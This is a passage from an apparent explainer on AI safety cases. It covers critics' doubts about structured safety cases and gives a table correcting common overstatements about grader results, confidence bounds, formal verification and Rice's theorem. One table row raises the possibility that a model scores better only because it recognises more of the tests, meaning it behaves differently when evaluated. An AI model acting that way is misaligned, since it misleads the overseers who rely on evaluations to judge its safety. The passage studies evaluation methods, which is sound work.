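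Other critics doubt that developers should be writing safety cases yet. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Cotra would have outside investigators come up with hypotheses about risk and test them, instead of checking the claims in a company's structured case. The danger they point to is real if a safety case has to conclude "safe", because its writers will then look for evidence that supports that conclusion. The danger is smaller if they may write "no conclusion" beside any claim, and if a gap in a necessary claim stops the release.

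### Common overstatements

| Overstatement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The grader flagged nothing, so the model is safe." | The violation rate on the tested population is below a bound that depends on the sample size and the grader's sensitivity. |
| "We are 95% confident that the model is safe." | The developer used a method whose bounds are correct at least 95% of the time. The probability that the model is safe also depends on what one believed beforehand. |
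| "The grader agrees with people 97% of the time, so it misses very little." | If violations make up 3% of cases or fewer, the grader could miss every one. |
| "The new model misbehaved less in tests, so it is better aligned." | It may be better aligned, or it may recognise more of the tests. |
| "We have formally verified the model." | A proof covers one stated property, for one system and a stated range of inputs. |
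| "No finite set of rules can define safe conduct." | Pérez-Acle's three rules each have a short, exact definition in arithmetic. What they lack is a procedure that can check every program against them. |
| "Real computers are finite, so Rice's theorem doesn't matter." | A correct verdict exists for every finite system, but computing it can take longer than anyone can wait. |
| "Rice's theorem proves alignment impossible." | No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is aligned. |

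The last overstatement comes from confusing building an aligned system with having a test that recognises every aligned system. The theorem can't show that there are no aligned programs, because it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If no program were aligned, a procedure that always answered "not aligned" would be right every time, so the question would be decidable. The theorem also doesn't address whether anyone can build an aligned system that is capable and useful.
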